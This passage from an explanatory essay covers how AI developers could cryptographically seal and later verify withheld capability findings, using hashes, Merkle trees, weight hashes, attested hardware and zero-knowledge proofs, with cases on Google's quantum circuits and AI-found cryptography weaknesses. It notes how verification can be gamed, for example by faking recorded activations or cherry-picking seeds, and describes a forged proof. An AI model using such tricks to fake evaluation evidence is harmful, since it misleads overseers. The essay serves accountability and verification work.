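| | Attempts to find two files with the same hash | Attempts to find a file for a given hash |
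|---|---:|---:|
| SHA-3-224 | 2<sup>112</sup> | 2<sup>224</sup> |
| SHA-3-512 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>512</sup> |

Nobody today can make even 2<sup>112</sup> attempts. But the only real drawback of SHA-3-512 is 72 more characters on a web page, so a commitment that may have to last for decades should use its full output.

An encrypted copy of the file is not a safe substitute for a commitment. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) explains that the owner can open a commitment in only one way, whereas some "deniable" forms of encryption let the owner decrypt the same data into different messages. The developer should also seal plain text where it can, because a hash fixes only a file's bytes, and some document formats can display different words from the same bytes depending on the software or the date.

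### Opening one part

With a single hash over the whole file, the developer has to show everything or nothing. A *Merkle tree* allows partial opening. It combines hashes in pairs, as a Certificate Transparency log does, but here the entries are the parts of one file. With four parts, and with H standing for the hash function, it looks like this:

```
h1 = H(nonce1 ‖ claim statement, dates, baseline,
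                negative results, doubts, signatures)
h2 = H(nonce2 ‖ protocol, grading, elicitation)
h3 = H(nonce3 ‖ task set)
h4 = H(nonce4 ‖ raw outputs)

h12  = H(h1 ‖ h2)
h34  = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

The developer publishes only the root as its commitment. To open part 1, it shows that part, nonce1, h2 and h34. A reader hashes part 1 with its nonce to get h1, combines h1 with h2 to get h12, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. If they match, part 1 belonged to the sealed file from the beginning. The reader learns nothing about the questions or the model's answers. If each of the eleven parts in the earlier table had its own place in the tree, opening one would take at most four extra hashes.

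Each part needs its own nonce. Once h2 is public, an attacker can try to guess part 2 separately, and a part with only a few settings might have very few possible versions.

The developer should also put each claim in the same part as whatever weakens it, because everything in one part opens together. If the high score and the doubts about it were in separate parts, the developer could open the score and leave the doubts sealed. Each part should be written so that it can be published without further cuts, although redacting text within a part is possible. Starling Lab's *Document Redaction* describes software that proves a published document differs from the original only by the black boxes drawn over it.

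How much a developer could ever open depends on the kind of finding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives a rough guide for biology evaluations in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Under its tiers, developers can publish the research question, the general method, the profile of the human participants and the study's limitations. Detailed threat models and methods should go only to trusted experts. Private question sets and specific ways to exploit a model should go to even fewer people, such as the developer, the evaluator and government agencies that need them. A developer following these tiers could open most of part 1 quite early and a summary of part 2. It might never open the task set, because attackers could use it as a guide and it could become useless as a test once models had trained on it.

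Some of the experts behind the guide want more openness when a developer says that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability, since there is less to hide. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The public would then see better evidence for reassuring claims than for alarming ones, and almost every withheld finding is alarming. Developers therefore have a good reason to seal the evidence in full, even when they expect to show very little of it for years.

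An attack technique is harder to split into public and sealed parts. A rival may be able to work out where to look from the algorithm's name and an estimate of the computation required, and a proof that the method works would disclose it. In some cases the developer can demonstrate a result instead. If an outsider encrypts a message with a fresh key and the developer reads it back, the developer has shown that it can break the encryption without revealing how. This only works if the developer has enough computing power to run the attack, which may not be true for the December findings. The developer can usually open the whole file once everyone has moved to other cryptography, but there may never be a safe date to open a file on a biological hazard.

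### Checking what stays hidden

A Merkle tree proves that the visible parts of the file are genuine, but not that the developer had a good reason to hide the rest. The developer may have blacked out a dangerous procedure or the name of an important customer.

Lawyers have the same problem. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents but may remove private material, such as medical details, and the other side suspects it of removing too much. Golle, Chow and Staddon (2008), in *Testable commitments*, proposed a way to check this without a judge or another trusted person reading the originals. The procedure in Palo Alto Research Center's *Method and apparatus for verifying integrity of redacted documents*, a patent on the idea, works as follows:

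1. For each passage it blacks out, the owner computes a special value from the words, their position and a secret key. It uses this value as the nonce and publishes the resulting commitment.
2. The recipient names a word or phrase that the owner had no right to remove.
3. The owner computes the nonce that this phrase would have had in that position and sends it over. The recipient uses a public key to check that the owner has computed it honestly.
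4. The recipient hashes the phrase with that nonce. If the result equals the published commitment, the phrase is what lies under the black box. If not, the box hides something else.

This scheme falls between an ordinary commitment, which nobody outside can test, and a hashmark, which everyone can test as often as they like. The recipient needs the owner's help to test each guess. The owner can count the guesses and would have to limit them, because a hundred are enough to reveal a score between 0 and 99. Anyone who breaks the public-key function can compute the nonces without the owner and guess without limit. A developer has reason to be wary of that now that AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography in current use.

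For a withheld finding, the technique suits fields with few possible entries. An auditor could ask whether the hidden rating is "low", or whether the hidden model is one the company already sells. The technique is much less useful for prose because it detects only exact matches. A developer that had blacked out "the test failed" could truthfully answer "no" when asked whether the hidden text is "the test was unsuccessful".

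## Weight hashes and rerunning the evaluation

The developer produces almost everything in a sealed file, so a determined sceptic can suspect it of inventing the results. The best answer is to run the test again, which requires everyone to agree on which model to test. A weight hash identifies the exact model. A product name is not enough, because a developer can update a model without renaming it, and a single training run leaves many saved versions, called checkpoints, with different abilities.

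A weight hash is most useful for capability evaluations, where the finding is about the model itself, and less useful for attack techniques, which experts can check without the model.

Nobody can tell from a weight hash what the model can do, because a weak model's hash looks just like a capable one's. The hash is useful only while somebody still has the weights to compare with it.

### Hashing a model with many files

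A large model usually consists of many files. Most hold weights, and a few smaller ones describe the layers or tell the software how to split text into *tokens*, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to identify the whole set. The developer hashes each file separately, lists the hashes in a *manifest*, and signs the manifest. A short one might look like this, with invented hashes:

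```
config.json         3a1f...
tokenizer.json      90c2...
weights-1-of-2      5be7...
weights-2-of-2      e418...
```

The hash of this list, the manifest, can serve as the weight hash. Changing a file changes its line in the manifest, which invalidates the signature. Developers can sign through Sigstore, whose public service records signatures in an open log. A developer that wants to hide a model's existence should sign with its own key, which the standard also allows, and put the manifest in the sealed file.

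The weakness of a weight hash is that it changes even when the model's behaviour doesn't. For example, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 3F000000 in a common 32-bit format, as 3F00 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, and as 3800 in float16, another 16-bit format. All three represent exactly 0.5, but the files differ, so their hashes do too. Changing the last byte of the bfloat16 version from 00 to 01 turns 0.5 into 0.50390625. Nobody is likely to notice this in a model with 32 billion weights, but the new hash will look nothing like the old one.

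A matching hash proves that two models are the same, but saving a model in another format changes its hash even if the model is the same. A developer that wanted to disown a finding could therefore convert the model and truthfully say that the one it sells has a different hash. To prevent this, developers should seal the hash of every version they use, along with the conversion program, so that others can repeat the conversion.

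*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes having protected hardware convert the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one, without showing anyone the weights. The statement proves which model the converted copy came from, but the copy may still be less capable. In the paper, a compressed 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, though other settings also differed slightly.

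### What else has to stay the same

The same weights can give very different results in different software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept the model from choosing its most likely next words. Users who wrote in English sometimes got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites a comparison in which some companies offering the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time.

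In the invented biology test from the previous section, model M answered 60 questions with web access and no refusal training. To make that test repeatable, the developer would also have to seal:

- the system prompt (the standing instructions that M received) and the exact wording of each question
- the *scaffold*, which is the code that lets M use tools, retry and keep notes
- the web pages M retrieved, because the web will have changed by the time of the rerun
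- any filters that were running outside the model, since a filter can block an answer that M is able to give
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly M picks its words, and the *seed*, the number from which the software generates that randomness
- the versions of the software and the type of chip.

Much of this is code or text, so the developer can hash it in the same way as the weights.

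### Why the answers change anyway

Even with all this fixed, a rerun seldom gives exactly the same text. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) adds up huge quantities of numbers for each token, and the order can depend on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers.

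Engineers can prevent reruns from producing different text if they control the hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that settles disputes by having independent parties repeat a calculation and compare the results bit by bit. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one that checks tokens before releasing them to the user and rolls back when it finds a mismatch. A developer could use either method for an important test, but someone who reruns the test in 2031 may no longer have the same chips, so the protocol should not depend on identical text.

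The simplest alternative is to compare scores. M averaged 71% over eight runs, with an interval of ±5 percentage points. If that interval reflects chance variation between runs, another eight runs should usually average within about seven points of the first eight (5 × √2). An average of 66% would be unremarkable, but 55% would suggest that something had changed. The developer should seal the rule for comparing scores in advance. The claim about M, for example, includes a limit of 60%.

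### Matching the answers to the weights

A similar score does not prove that M wrote the original answers, because another model could also score 71%. The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR can test this if the developer has kept the answers and the seed:

1. When M writes, it gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise generated from the seed and picks the token with the highest total.
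2. Later, a verifier with the same weights feeds the finished answer through the model. This is quicker than writing it again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. The verifier adds the same noise and sees which token it would have picked at each point.
4. If its choice differs from the recorded token, the verifier calculates the gap between them:

gap = (score + noise of the verifier's token) − (score + noise of the recorded token)

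If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. Rounding errors cause a few small gaps, while a different model causes more and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on other machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the original model from a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, compression of the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

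Other methods compare the model's internal activity and need far fewer tokens. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that someone cheating could write any text, run it through the model and record the matching activity. Token-DiFR is better for a sealed file because the seed leaves very little choice about the text. An outsider should supply the seed, though, or the developer could try hundreds of seeds and keep the most impressive answers.

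### Running the test in protected hardware

The verifier in Token-DiFR needs the weights, which a developer will not want to hand over if the model is dangerous. One solution is a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what is inside. The chip also provides *attestation*, a signed record of the software it loaded, which outsiders can check.

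In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor submits its questions and grading code, and the developer submits encrypted weights. The hardware hashes everything, runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes to the score. Neither side sees the other's secrets. For a withheld finding, the developer could put the signed statement in the sealed file instead of publishing it.

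Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors, which made it very slow and expensive. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure seems to leave out the cost of the protection. By their prices, the protected run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

Newer GPUs have this protection built in, and it slows them much less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a 1.5–3% loss for a 229-billion-parameter model on the newer B200 after the software was tuned. Without tuning, the loss could reach 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection was secure. They work for Confidential.ai, but the H100 results make their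 low figures plausible. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid attested evaluations of large models.

The test result still depends on trusting the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA does not intend its H100 protection to stop sophisticated physical attacks. A developer testing its own model in its own building has physical access to the chip and may have a motive to tamper with it. The test would be more convincing in a data centre that an outsider controls, but the weights would then have to leave the developer's premises. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. That makes the score harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model.

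### Proving the result with mathematics

A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model and produces a proof that those weights gave the model's answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) was the first paper to show this for evaluations of many kinds of model. Its method produces a separate proof for each of the model's answers, includes the weight hash in every proof, and bundles the proofs so that readers can work out the score. This worked for small image classifiers, but for the largest language model tested, which had only 250,000 parameters, proving each token took 46 minutes.

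Progress since then has been fast:

| | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---:|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM, 2024, as Karvonen and colleagues report | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass through the model |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt |

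In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generates proofs for whole answers on a single GPU, but the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each leaks a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 would reveal the model. FlashProve, which Anthropic built, hides the weights. *Maverick* (2026) reports its proving time for a single token, and Solberg reports that it is faster in batches. By default, FlashProve checks only that one token was the model's top choice, and it does not check random sampling.

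Two papers report results for even larger models, but both results are partial. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapted the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 but timed only some of its parts, and one matrix multiplication took 57 hours. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reached 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the layers.

The cost of proving a short test is now reasonable. M's 60 questions and eight runs make 480 answers. If M were a 32-billion-parameter model and each question and answer fitted into 4,096 tokens, Solberg's system would take about 12 hours on one GPU and cost about $31. A test in which the model works for days with outside tools would be much harder to prove, because the longest text Solberg proved had 16,384 tokens.

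These systems work with whole numbers, so they also prove results about a converted copy of the model rather than the original. Wang's conversion increased DeepSeek-V3 from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. Solberg's copy of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 was worse at predicting text, and its top prediction differed from the original's on 14% of tokens. Converted copies of two similar models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A dangerous skill that requires hundreds of correct steps might degrade more. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid conversion by proving answers from ordinary serving software, but a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

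Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer ran the calculation correctly, not that the test is good. If another AI model grades the answers, the developer also has to prove that the grading was run correctly.

### When the model no longer exists

A developer that finds a checkpoint dangerous might retrain the model to remove the dangerous skill and delete the old weights. This may be responsible, but it makes the evaluation impossible to rerun on that checkpoint. The developer cannot recreate the checkpoint by repeating the training, because small differences in the arithmetic would almost certainly produce different weights and a different hash. A developer that had exaggerated its finding could also cite safety as its reason for deleting the weights.

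Storage is cheap, so the main argument against keeping the weights is the risk of theft. DeepSeek-V3's 680 gigabytes would fit on one disk, and a thief could copy them over a 500-megabit connection in about three hours. A stolen checkpoint would be especially dangerous if the developer had removed its refusal training for the test.

Keeping an encrypted copy of the checkpoint on a disconnected machine adds little risk if the developer still runs a model with the same skill. If no other model has that skill, keeping the copy may be the most dangerous part of the protocol, though the risk falls as other models gain the skill.

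The developer can also collect better evidence before it deletes anything. South and colleagues suggest running the model first and proving the answers later, but the developer must keep the weights until the proofs are finished. It could instead run the test in attested hardware or let an outside evaluator repeat it, then seal the signed result. Later readers could not test the model on new questions, but they would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.

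When a developer commits to a capability finding, it should therefore also commit to keeping the model's weights for a limited time. It could promise to keep an encrypted copy offline for two years, or until models that anyone can download have the same skill, whichever comes first. If the risk of theft becomes too great, it could delete the copy early, but only after an outside evaluator has repeated the test. It should also publish the deletion date so that nobody plans a rerun that is no longer possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had deleted the weights, because no hash or proof can show that it has not kept another copy.

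## What the announcement itself gives away

A developer can seal its file perfectly and still tell outsiders something by publishing the commitment. The objection to doing so has four steps:

1. People who know that an attack exists have a better idea of where to look for it.
2. Looking is now cheap, because AI models can do much of the searching.
3. A public commitment tells people that an attack exists.
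4. So a commitment can spread the danger that the developer is trying to contain.

Two cases from 2026 test this argument. Google published hashes and a proof with its claim but withheld the method, while Anthropic and OpenAI published only a claim.

### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin wallets among other things, relies on a way of adding points on a curve. A wallet's owner picks a secret number *k* and adds together *k* copies of a fixed point G to get the public key, *k*G. Repeated doubling makes this quick. For example, 13G takes three doublings (2G, 4G, 8G) and two additions (8G + 4G + G). Working back from *k*G to *k* takes an ordinary computer about 2<sup>128</sup> steps with the best published methods. A large quantum computer could do it far faster with Shor's algorithm, in which most of the computation is adding points.

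Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a way to add points on a quantum computer using far fewer resources. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recalls that he had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would require. This time he met resistance, since some companies might not be able to replace their cryptography in time. As a compromise, Google published the resource estimate without the method at the end of March 2026. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company consulted the US government and wanted to let others check the claim without showing attackers how to carry out the attack.

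Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), gives SHA-256 hashes of two secret circuits, lists of instructions for adding two elliptic-curve points. One circuit needs at most 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, an operation that is resource-intensive on quantum hardware. A full attack would repeat the addition 28 times. Nobody has a machine that could run it. Bischoff puts the record in July at just under 100 logical qubits.

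With each hash, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden circuit had passed a test. The test program ran the circuit on 9,024 pairs of points, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates. It derived the pairs from the circuit's hash, so Google could not simply choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one pair in a thousand would have had about one chance in 8,000 of passing.

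But the program had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used these bugs in mid-April to produce a valid proof of a false claim. Google's program identified each operation by a number from 0 to 17 but did not reject numbers outside this range, and some of those made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also did not check that a gate's output was separate from its inputs, so the firm could erase bits in a way that no real quantum circuit can. The forged circuit used almost six million Toffoli gates, but Google's software accepted a proof that the circuit used none.

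Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still held. But anyone who trusted the original proof was also trusting that the program had no such bugs. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it.

Forging a proof did not reveal Google's method. Bischoff writes that the method stayed secret for only a few days, but the dates show that it lasted about two months. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits that Gidney said used the same key ideas. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, reports using about 1.5% more qubits than Google and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. By September, others had done better still:

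| | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Method public? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Google, fewest qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
| Open contest (September) | 1,151 | 1.3 million | Yes |

*Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) gives the figures for Schrottenloher's two circuits, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) gives the contest result.

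### Did the announcement help?

Gidney thinks announcing a secret result draws people to the problem, and knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find one. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney adds that a violent attacker can learn from an announcement whom to threaten.

The timing somewhat supports his view. Google's team had already explained the key idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Ivezic dates that paper to October 2025. Nobody published a matching circuit in the five months before Google's announcement, but Schrottenloher did so two months after it.

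He may have been close anyway, since Ivezic notes that he had already co-written a design with about as many qubits as Google's, though with roughly a thousand times as many gates. Trail of Bits mentions related work that another group posted within days of Google's announcement, probably too soon to be a response to it. The announcement probably sped up the rediscovery, but one case cannot show by how much.

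The hashes did not help him, but Google's earlier paper supplied the idea. Google had also named the exact curve and calculation and given the numbers to beat, which made its claim useful to defenders but also gave rivals a target. If Google had published the two hashes without explanation, rivals would have learned only that it had sealed two files.

### How cheap is the search?

Schrottenloher's paper has one author and appeared within two months, so the search took an expert little effort even if he used no AI. AI has made it easier for others to join in. Gidney reported in June that Google's paper had directly prompted a public contest to improve the same calculation. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) credits several of the important advances in such a contest to people working with AI agents. The best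 result in *ECDSA.Fail* roughly halved the product of qubits and gates for Google's low-gate circuit. By then, though, contestants could study Schrottenloher's published design, so the contest is good evidence that AI makes it easy to improve a known method, but weaker evidence that AI can recover a method from an announcement alone.

Finding ordinary software flaws takes even less effort. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe an AI auditor that found a serious flaw in code for another zero-knowledge system. The flaw would have let someone forge certain proofs. Chaliasos and Pham had started with commercial models and a simple prompt, and they needed only a quick human check to decide the finding was worth reporting.

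The December weaknesses suggest that the strongest models can find new attacks on cryptography without a public hint. The joint statement, as Anthropic published it, says both companies were testing unreleased models, which few people can access. The companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models so that they don't help develop new attacks. Searching for attacks is therefore easy for a few laboratories and may soon be easy for many others. Easier search makes a hint more dangerous, but it also shortens how long hiding the hint is useful.

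### The week of the encryption warnings

The first public clue may have come from an internal instruction. On 30 November, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the report, which listed four areas of mathematics. Readers soon connected the instruction to a particular discovery, though the two may have been unrelated.

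The three US agencies that announced the discoveries on 2 December, including the NSA, named no algorithm. In a separate notice, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In its technical guidance, the NSA explained which older methods to look for and which they could use as a stopgap.

Outsiders compared the two lists within hours. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA had flagged common elliptic-curve systems with 256-bit keys but not RSA, an older system based on multiplying large primes. He concluded that those curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure. The NSA had preferred larger curves and RSA in its earlier guidance, so Hurst would have expected the same list even without a new attack.

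A list is evidence of an attack only if the NSA was more likely to publish it because of one. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% belief that these curves are affected. If the NSA would have published the list anyway, the belief should stay at 30%. If the NSA would certainly have published it after an attack but only half the time otherwise, the belief should rise to 46%:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46

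More hints followed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one common curve was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than other people do. British officials would not name the algorithms, but *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that they confirmed the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the attack on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had published that week.

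By 5 December the rumours had gone from vague to specific, as Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*. They may still be wrong. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outsiders could not tell which remarks drew on secret information, and that the people who knew the facts had, as he understood it, sworn not to discuss them.

The companies' joint statement that day did not name the affected systems either. Neither their statement nor the agencies' mentions a hash, a proof or any other public commitment. The companies may have given the government dated documents, but the public cannot check them. So in this case the hints came from official guidance and from people who seemed to know something, not from a commitment.

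### What a hash would have added

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had each sealed a file and printed its hash below the joint statement. Once the methods became public, readers could have checked several things:

- whether the two companies had found the same weakness
- how much computing power each thought an attack would need, and so whether it was fair to say that there was no immediate threat
- whether a company that later claimed credit for a particular attack really had it by 5 December.

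The hashes would not have shown whether the companies found the weaknesses independently, because the companies could have shared their findings before sealing them. They also would not have calmed anyone that week. A zero-knowledge proof or a live demonstration might have been more convincing at the time, but either would probably have had to identify the affected system.

By 5 December, the joint statement had already revealed that the weaknesses existed and what field they were in. Publishing two hashes with proper nonces would have revealed little more, only that each company had sealed a file.

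Publishing earlier would have been riskier. If either company had posted a hash labelled "cryptography" in the autumn, outsiders would have learned that it had found something before the government had prepared any advice. Most of the harm would have come from the label, because it revealed the field.

### What a register entry can leak

A public entry can give away five kinds of information:

| Information | How an attacker could use it |
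|---|---|
| Existence of a finding | To start a search knowing that it can succeed |
| Field | To put all the effort into one area |
| Severity | To decide whether the search is worth the cost |
| Date | To guess which model made the finding, and so how capable a model the search needs |
| Number of findings | To notice a sudden rise and infer that a new model or method is responsible |

The field is often the most useful detail an announcement gives an attacker. For example, an attacker who can try 100 ideas a year would need 20 years to work through 20 promising fields with 100 ideas in each. If the announcement names the field, the attacker would need only one year.

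The same information can be harmless to announce for one kind of finding and dangerous for another. People already assume that web browsers have undiscovered flaws, so Anthropic revealed little when it listed hashes for two browser attacks in April. Announcing a mathematical weakness in a trusted encryption method would reveal more, because far fewer people assume one exists. Details can also reveal more together than separately. An entry for a critical cryptography finding, dated a week after a laboratory finishes training a new model, would suggest both where to look and which model to use.

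Adding nothing to the register can also be revealing. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, who expects the best quantum algorithms to go unpublished from now on. He warns that if academic papers on a subject suddenly stopped appearing, the silence would be a sign. A developer that stopped adding its usual weekly entries would attract suspicion in the same way.

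### Making entries less informative

The simplest remedy is to leave the subject and severity out of the announcement. The developer still states both in the sealed file, so it cannot change them later, but outsiders can no longer tell which entries deserve attention. Without the labels on Anthropic's April hashes, for example, nobody could have asked why the report on the certificate flaw was still sealed.

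**Batching** obscures the dates of findings. If a developer publishes new entries only every three months, outsiders can date a finding only to within a quarter. The developer can also hide the number of findings by putting each batch into a Merkle tree and publishing only the root. The tree should always have the same number of leaves, say 1,024, with random values in the empty ones, because otherwise the length of the proof for an opened entry would hint at how many findings there were.

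If a developer publishes its commitments in quarterly batches and a rival publishes the same finding mid-quarter, the developer could not prove that it already had the finding. To avoid this, the developer could send each commitment to a registrar immediately and let the registrar publish the batch later. The public would then have to trust the dates that the registrar recorded privately.

**Dummy entries** hide which commitments are real. If a developer seals a finding in two weeks of the year and publishes dummies in ten others, an outsider who sees an entry knows only that it has a 2 in 12 chance of being real.

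Dummies also let a developer seal conflicting predictions and later call the wrong ones dummies. To rule this out, the developer could make each dummy from a nonce and the word "dummy", and promise to open them all after two years. A prediction could not pass as a dummy because its file would contain the wrong text. But once the developer had opened every dummy, everyone would know that the remaining entries were real, so the dummies would only have delayed the leak.

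**Fixed-interval commitments** go further, by making the register look the same whether or not the developer has found anything:

1. The developer keeps a private list of sealed files.
2. At noon every Monday, its software combines the list with a new nonce, hashes the result and publishes the hash. It does this even if nobody has added a file.
3. To open a file later, the developer shows that it was on the list behind a particular Monday's hash.

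Without a new nonce each week, an unchanged list would produce the same hash, and outsiders would see when the developer added something. With a new nonce, a new hash appears every week whether or not the list has changed, so outsiders learn nothing from its appearance. They would likewise learn nothing from the appearance of an NSA list that the agency would have published with or without an attack.

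The developer has to start publishing weekly hashes before it has anything to hide, because starting just after a breakthrough would hint that it had made one. Ideally, all the leading developers would start on the same day and automate the process, so that a missed week would indicate a technical fault rather than an executive's decision.

The drawback is that the public learns nothing either. A developer with fifty findings and a developer with none publish the same kind of hash every Monday. Outsiders cannot demand that the developer open a file they don't know exists. The private list could also contain dozens of conflicting predictions. Numbering the files and having to reveal the total whenever one is opened would make this harder to hide, but would also disclose the number of findings. An outside auditor could instead inspect the whole list in private and report whether the files contradict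 one another.

### When defenders need the warning

All these remedies would tell outsiders less, but people who run vulnerable systems have good reason to want to know more. Replacing cryptography can take years, and organisations put it off. Martin reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery should end any idea that the existing deadlines were optional. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew what they had found, sped up their own migrations.

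A vague warning can itself do harm. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that people read the NSA's notice as anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine". Soghoian fears a rushed migration that costs more and causes more outages than a planned one. People who know which systems are affected can replace those first.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, was more specific. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the foundation announced that a cryptographic system behind privacy apps such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to today's computers. The foundation urged users to withdraw their money, but said ordinary wallets were safe. The announcement revealed to attackers which system to study, but it also gave users a step they could take that day. It is unclear whether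 the warning is connected to the findings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Gidney now favours open publication for quantum attacks like his. His case is strong when no machine can yet run the attack, as with his circuits, and defenders need accurate estimates of the resources it would take so they can plan. The case is weaker for a method that works on existing computers, because attackers could use it before defenders finish replacing their systems. Even for software flaws, which are much quicker to fix, Trail of Bits cites a customary delay of 30 days between releasing a patch and publishing the full technical details.

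A developer can keep its warnings separate from the register by publishing an opaque hash every week and issuing a plain-language warning when defenders need to act. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been doing this since the spring, they could have written on 5 December that their evidence was already sealed in one of their weekly hashes, without saying which one. Their discovery dates would have stayed private, and readers would have known that a file existed and that they could ask for it one day.

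For some findings, a public warning would help attackers more than defenders. If a model were good at a particular step in making a biological weapon, naming the step would tell attackers what to ask for, while most of the public could do nothing about it. The developer should then warn only those who can act, such as health agencies and companies that sell the necessary materials, and publish nothing but the weekly hash.

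## Who may read, open or block a sealed finding

A health agency that is privately warned about a biological finding may need to read the evidence, but it does not need to publish it and may want to stop others from doing so. A protocol should therefore specify separately who may read a file, who may publish it and who may forbid its publication.

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could read about flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but confidentiality terms limited whom they could tell. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that the terms stopped partners from warning other trusted organisations, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partners themselves had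 asked for confidentiality. That is plausible, since some of the flaws were presumably in their own products.

### Why somebody else needs a copy

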